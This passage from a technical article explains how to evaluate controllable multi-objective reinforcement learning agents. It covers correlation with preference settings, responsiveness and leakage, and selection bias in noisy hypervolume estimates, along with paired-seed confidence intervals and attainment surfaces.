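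It also scores an agent highest when the result rises at every step, which isn't always what the user wants. With the humanoid's five results, the best choice at a weight of 0 or 0.25 on adherence is the sprint, which has an adherence of 10. At 0.5 it is the policy with 80, and at 0.75 or 1 it is the one with 95. An agent that made these choices would achieve the full 79.25, but the ties would reduce its ρ to 0.95, while the agent in the first table has a ρ of 1 and achieves only 75.

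With three or more objectives, an agent can follow every weighting perfectly and still show less of a behaviour when that behaviour's weight is higher. Suppose a user can put weight on a low head, a low chest and speed. A weighting of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 puts more weight on a low head than one of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but the second should produce a lower head because lowering the chest also lowers the head. The 30 weightings in the three games varied all the weights at once, so this may explain some of MOPPO's lower correlations. Raising one weight while keeping the others in fixed proportions avoids the problem.

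Finally, the task itself can cause a low correlation. If one policy is best on every objective, a good agent should behave the same way at every setting. Its results then differ only by chance, which makes ρ meaningless, or they don't differ at all, which makes it undefined. A researcher can check for this by training a separate agent on each objective. If these agents get similar results, the task has no trade-off for the setting to control.

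### What to report beside the hypervolume

Huang and colleagues add two quantities, responsiveness and leakage. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk with adjustable weights on five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each weight from 0.05 to 0.95 across 15 settings, keeping the other four in fixed proportion to one another. Responsiveness is the average change in an aspect's own score per unit of weight, and leakage is the average size of the change in the other four scores.

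One training method combined the rewards at the start. Another combined the advantages instead, as MOPPO does.

| Measure | Rewards combined at the start | Advantages combined later |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 |
| Responsiveness | 0.454 | 0.232 |
| Leakage | 0.285 | 0.108 |
| Pairs of settings in the right order (%) | 85 | 81 |

The first method had the larger hypervolume and the stronger response, but its other styles also changed more. The second method failed on smoothness, which can't be seen in the averages over the five styles. Its smoothness weight had a responsiveness of 0.009, and 53 per cent of pairs were in the right order, compared with about 50 per cent by chance.

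Responsiveness reduces to the last result minus the first, divided by 0.9, because the settings are evenly spaced and the results in between cancel out of the formula. An agent that changed smoothly across the settings could therefore get the same score as one that swung back and forth. A plot of the results at every setting would show the difference.

The sweeps are much better evidence than hypervolume of whether an agent responds to preferences. Huang and colleagues also argue from hypervolume that all their agents respond, since an agent that always scored 0.5 on all five styles would have a hypervolume of only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But an agent that always scored 0.8 would have 0.33, more than any of theirs.

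A paper on a controllable agent could report the following, mostly from test episodes it already needs for the front:

| Report | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every measure plotted against the setting | A reversed, flat or erratic response |
| Rank correlation for each measure, with the number of settings | One measure that the user can't steer |
| Change in each measure from the lowest setting to the highest | A response too small to matter |
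| Change in the other measures over the same range | Side effects of a change in setting |
| Delivered expected utility, and the version with free choice | Good results that users don't get at their own settings |
| Share of settings with non-dominated results | Settings that no user should choose |
| The same scores for an agent without the input | Scores that need no control at all |

If the setting is a cost limit, the main check is whether the agent's cost stays within each requested limit. Rank correlation between cost and limit does not test this, because it is perfect whenever cost rises consistently with the limit, even if cost always exceeds it.

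Mousa and colleagues report several of these figures for their four-legged robot. In simulation, 67 of the 100 weightings gave non-dominated results, and the average correlation between weight and result was 0.843. On a real robot, with five trials per condition, changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30 per cent, position error by up to 39 per cent and the largest body tilt by up to 59 per cent, compared with balanced weights.

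## Allowing for noise and selection

Every point on a front is an estimate that varies with the test episodes, the training seeds, and the researcher's choice of which runs or points to keep. For example, another five trials with the four-legged robot would have given somewhat different percentages.

### Episodes and seeds

Suppose a researcher trains an agent with k seeds and tests each trained policy on m episodes. The variance of the average score is

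s²/k + e²/(km),

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and e is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. If s is 10 and e is 20, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.2 |

With five seeds, running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error. A researcher who treated the 50 episodes in the top row as 50 independent results would report a standard error of about 3.2, which is much too small. *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this mistake by averaging the 30 test episodes of each training run into one score and calculating intervals from those scores.

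*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how much confidence intervals depend on the number of seeds. It reports 95 per cent intervals for the final scores of every baseline, each trained with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the interval averaged about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn anything useful. Small samples can also make results look more precise than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

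*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, still uses three seeds, and the spreads in the SCIQL table come from five seeds.

### Why a noisy front looks too good

Suppose two settings both have a true return of 50, and the estimate for each has a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher one is, on average, 50 + 5/√π, or about 52.8. With ten such settings the highest estimate averages 57.7, and with a hundred it averages 62.5. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, calls this maximisation bias. A researcher can report a better score just by trying more settings, so the guide recommends trying the same number of settings for every method.

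The bias is smaller when the settings really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement of the best-looking candidate as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average of the largest of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. Take ten settings whose true returns have a standard deviation of 5 and whose errors also have a standard deviation of 5. Then h² is 0.5, σ is 7.1 and κ is 1.54. The best-looking setting appears to be 10.9 above the average, and half of that lead is luck.

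Removing dominated points from a noisy front causes the same bias, because a truly dominated setting gets onto the front only when its errors are favourable. Suppose a setting has the same adherence as a rival but a true return 5 lower, and the only uncertainty is in its measured return, which has a standard deviation of 5. It will look better than the rival in 16 per cent of experiments, and in those its return will be overstated by 7.6 on average.

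Noise also makes the measured hypervolume tend to grow as more settings are tested. Suppose every setting of an agent has a true adherence and return of 50, with independent errors of standard deviation 5 on both measures. The true hypervolume relative to the reference point (0, 0) is 2,500 however many settings there are.

| Settings tested | Average measured hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
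| 2 | 2,774 |
| 3 | 2,917 |
| 5 | 3,082 |

Five settings give a hypervolume 23 per cent too large. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula that explains the growth. If S(u) is the chance that one noisy result is at least as good as point u on both measures, then n independent results have an expected hypervolume of

∫ [1 − (1 − S(u))ⁿ] du.

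If a single result reaches a given point 10 per cent of the time, at least one of five results will reach it 41 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty will reach it 88 per cent of the time.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports this effect in practice. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a front from noisy simulations, then re-evaluated each of its solutions 100 times. Each solution's new results formed a cloud, and its point on the original front was one of the luckiest outliers. At higher noise levels, the fronts looked reasonable, but the researchers could not reproduce them.

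### Pooling, averaging or keeping seeds separate

The same formula applies when a researcher pools the results of several seeds and removes the dominated points. If the seeds in the example above produce different policies, the pooled front is real, and somebody who trains all five policies and keeps them can use it, but a user who trains once gets 2,500 on average. Keeping only the best run has a similar effect. The MOPPO study kept the best of 30, and the best of 30 normal draws is about two standard deviations above the mean. Choosing among checkpoints adds more candidates.

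Another option is to average each setting's results over the seeds and compute one hypervolume from the averages. This can give a very different answer from computing a hypervolume for each seed and averaging those. Here are two hypothetical agents, each with one setting and two seeds, and results written as (adherence, return):

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the two seeds | (80, 20) and (20, 80) | (80, 80) and (20, 20) |
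| Average of the per-seed hypervolumes | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Hypervolume of the averaged point | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Hypervolume of the pooled points | 2,800 | 6,400 |

Both agents average (50, 50), although neither achieved that result on any seed. According to *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties*, the average hypervolume of a single setting equals the hypervolume of its average result plus the covariance of the two measures. The covariance is −900 for X, because its seeds gain on one measure what they lose on the other. It is +900 for Y, because its seeds do well or badly on both. With several settings, the average hypervolume also depends on the covariance between one setting's adherence and its neighbour's return. It equals the hypervolume of the average results if all the errors are independent and no setting ever dominates another.

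The average of the per-seed hypervolumes is the hypervolume a user can expect from one training run, so it is usually the one to report. The areas recalculated for SCIQL and SORL come from averaged points instead.

### Choosing on some episodes and scoring on others

The remedy for selection bias is to choose settings on one set of episodes and score them on another. A researcher can test all the settings on the first set, remove those that look dominated, and run fresh episodes for the rest. Only the fresh scores go into the hypervolume. In the example with two equal settings, the one that looked better in the first test would then average 50 instead of 52.8.

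Testing a chosen training setting, such as a learning rate, requires new seeds as well as new episodes, because the setting may have scored well by chance on the original seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes the common practice of choosing a version with a few seeds and then training it with many new ones. It warns that the resulting narrow interval describes only the chosen version, which may not be the best one. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the bias from choosing the best version separately for each task. With ten or fewer seeds, this bias was several times larger than the bias from choosing one version for all tasks.

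A setting that was on the front when the researcher chose it may also be dominated on fresh data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for ordinary machine learning models in *Mind the Gap*. Dropping the dominated setting makes the method look too good, since a user could have picked it. Computing a new front from every setting's results on the fresh data brings back the selection bias.

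They therefore calculate two hypervolumes from the fresh scores of the chosen settings. The optimistic one assumes users pick the settings that turn out well, and the pessimistic one assumes users pick those that turn out badly. They tried both hypervolumes on a random forest and a linear model that had to predict credit risk with high precision and high recall.

| Settings tried | Model | Hypervolume when choosing | Fresh, pessimistic | Fresh, optimistic |
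|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random forest | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 50 | Linear | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.599 |
| 200 | Random forest | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 200 | Linear | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| 500 | Random forest | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| 500 | Linear | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

Between 200 and 500 settings, the random forest's hypervolume rose on the data used for choosing, but its pessimistic hypervolume fell. Feurer and colleagues call one model better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. By this rule, the linear model is better after 50 settings, the random forest is better after 200, and the comparison is undecided after 500.

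Their dataset was fixed, whereas a simulator can supply as many fresh episodes as a researcher has time to run. Running many is worthwhile because some bias remains even with fresh scores if the chosen settings are close together. If two settings both have true scores of (50, 50), the measured hypervolume is on average 11 per cent too large when the errors have a standard deviation of 5. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 cuts this to 2 per cent, but takes 25 times as many episodes.

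### One hypervolume per seed, and an interval for the difference

A sound comparison of agents A and B could go as follows:

1. Fix the reference point and the scale of each measure before seeing the results.
2. Train both agents with the same list of seeds. If an agent consists of eleven separate policies, one seed covers all eleven.
3. For each agent and seed, choose the settings on one set of episodes, score them on fresh ones and compute the hypervolume.
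4. For each seed, subtract B's hypervolume from A's.
5. Report the average difference and a confidence interval for it.

The reference point has to be the same for every seed. If the researcher recalculated it from the worst result under each seed, one bad run could enlarge both agents' areas and the difference between them.

Here is an invented example, with hypervolume as a percentage of the largest possible area:

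| Seed | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 48 | 7 |

The average difference is 4, with a standard deviation of 2.24, so the standard error is 2.24/√5 = 1. For five seeds, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from 1.2 to 6.8. If the researcher ignored the pairing and compared the two columns as separate samples, the interval would run from about −7 to 15 and would not show which agent is better.

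Pairing helps here because a seed that is good for A is also good for B. In general, the variance of the average difference over n paired seeds is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy, comparing a government that could pay a basic income with one that could not. Over 22 seeds, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired one ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and so included zero.

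The correlations in that simulation were between 0.68 and 0.99, but the two governments differed in only one policy. Two unrelated training methods may use their random numbers so differently that their results are only weakly correlated even when they share a seed. Pairing then hardly narrows the interval, and it widens the interval if the correlation is negative.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* offers a good model for reporting. The compared versions share their seeds, and the researchers compute intervals with a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on seeds drawn at random, with repeats, from the original list. They also correct for testing many tasks at once, and they report a hypervolume result only if the same version stays ahead under two reference points and two ways of normalising the scores.

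### Attainment surfaces

An interval for the average hypervolume does not show which part of the front varies between runs. Suppose a third agent, Z, scores (40, 40) with every seed. Its hypervolume is 1,600, the same as X's whether X scores (80, 20) or (20, 80). The paired differences are all zero, but only Z satisfies a user who needs 40 on both measures.

An attainment surface shows this difference. For any point z on the plot, let α(z) be the share of runs in which at least one setting is as good as z on both measures. The 50 per cent attainment surface is the edge of the region where α(z) is at least one half. Fonseca and Fleming (1996) introduced these surfaces in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, where the 50 per cent surface corresponds to the median and the 25 and 75 per cent surfaces to the quartiles.

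To draw the surfaces, a researcher can take each minimum adherence in turn and list the best return each run achieves at or above it. Suppose the returns from five runs at a minimum adherence of 60 are 0, 55, 58, 60 and 62, where 0 means that no setting reached 60. The 50 per cent surface is then at 58 and the 80 per cent surface at 55, while the average is only 47. The surfaces show that one run failed and the other four did about equally well. They also show a user with a fixed limit how reliably an agent achieves a given return within it. Watanabe provides a Python tool that computes the surfaces exactly for two measures.

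Fonseca and Fleming ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on a control-design problem. The one with techniques that push solutions apart did better at the extremes of the front and worse in the middle, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 99 per cent, the difference in the middle was no longer significant. Fonseca and Fleming warn that this kind of comparison involves many tests, and that tests at neighbouring points are probably not independent.

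Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca (2011) link attainment surfaces to hypervolume in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators*, proving that the expected hypervolume is the integral of α(z) over the region beyond the reference point. For X, both runs cover an area of 400 and one run covers another 2,400, so the average hypervolume is 400 + 2,400/2 = 1,600. An area that every run covers therefore adds as much to the average as an area twice as large that half of the runs cover.

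The surfaces treat each point separately, which can mislead. X's 50 per cent surface passes through both (80, 20) and (20, 80), but no single run reaches both. Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Second-Order Attainment Function*, consider points in pairs. Their second-order function gives the chance that one run reaches both points, which is zero for these two.

### Performance measures under noise

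Noise also affects the user, who must choose a setting from the published estimates. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes three possible errors. The list of solutions may omit a good one that looks dominated or include a dominated one that looks good, and the user may pick the wrong solution from a correct list because its estimates are too favourable.

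Researchers often score the chosen solutions by their true values, when these are known. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021), for instance, computes hypervolume from noise-free values. Branke objects that this ignores the third error and gives an algorithm no credit for accurate estimates.

Branke's alternative, nR2, is a noisy version of the standard R2 measure, which is a form of expected utility. It simulates the user's choice by having each user pick the solution with the best estimated value but receive its true value. Branke compared the two measures, for which lower scores are better, on the same solutions with increasing noise in the estimates. As the largest possible error rose from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 computed from the estimates improved from 12.7 to 7.1, although the solutions were the same, while nR2 worsened from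 13.0 to 13.4.

Branke leaves a similar version of hypervolume to future work. It could be based on interpreting hypervolume as the share of demands that an agent can meet. For each demand, a simulated user would pick a setting that appears to meet both minimums on one set of episodes, and the demand would count as met only if that setting also met them on fresh episodes. The result would depend on how users choose when several settings appear good enough.

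Reinforcement learning research on this question is still at an early stage. Hernández and Santana point out that most multi-objective performance measures were designed for problems without randomness. They apply hypervolume to estimated average returns, but call for a detailed analysis of the measures. *Uncertainty Quantification of the Hypervolume for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Millán and Hernández Castellanos, 2025) uses uncertainty in the hypervolume to decide which agents an evolutionary search should favour. In tests of four algorithms on tasks with up to four objectives, the most effective guide was expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would raise the hypervolume, given the uncertainty about its scores.
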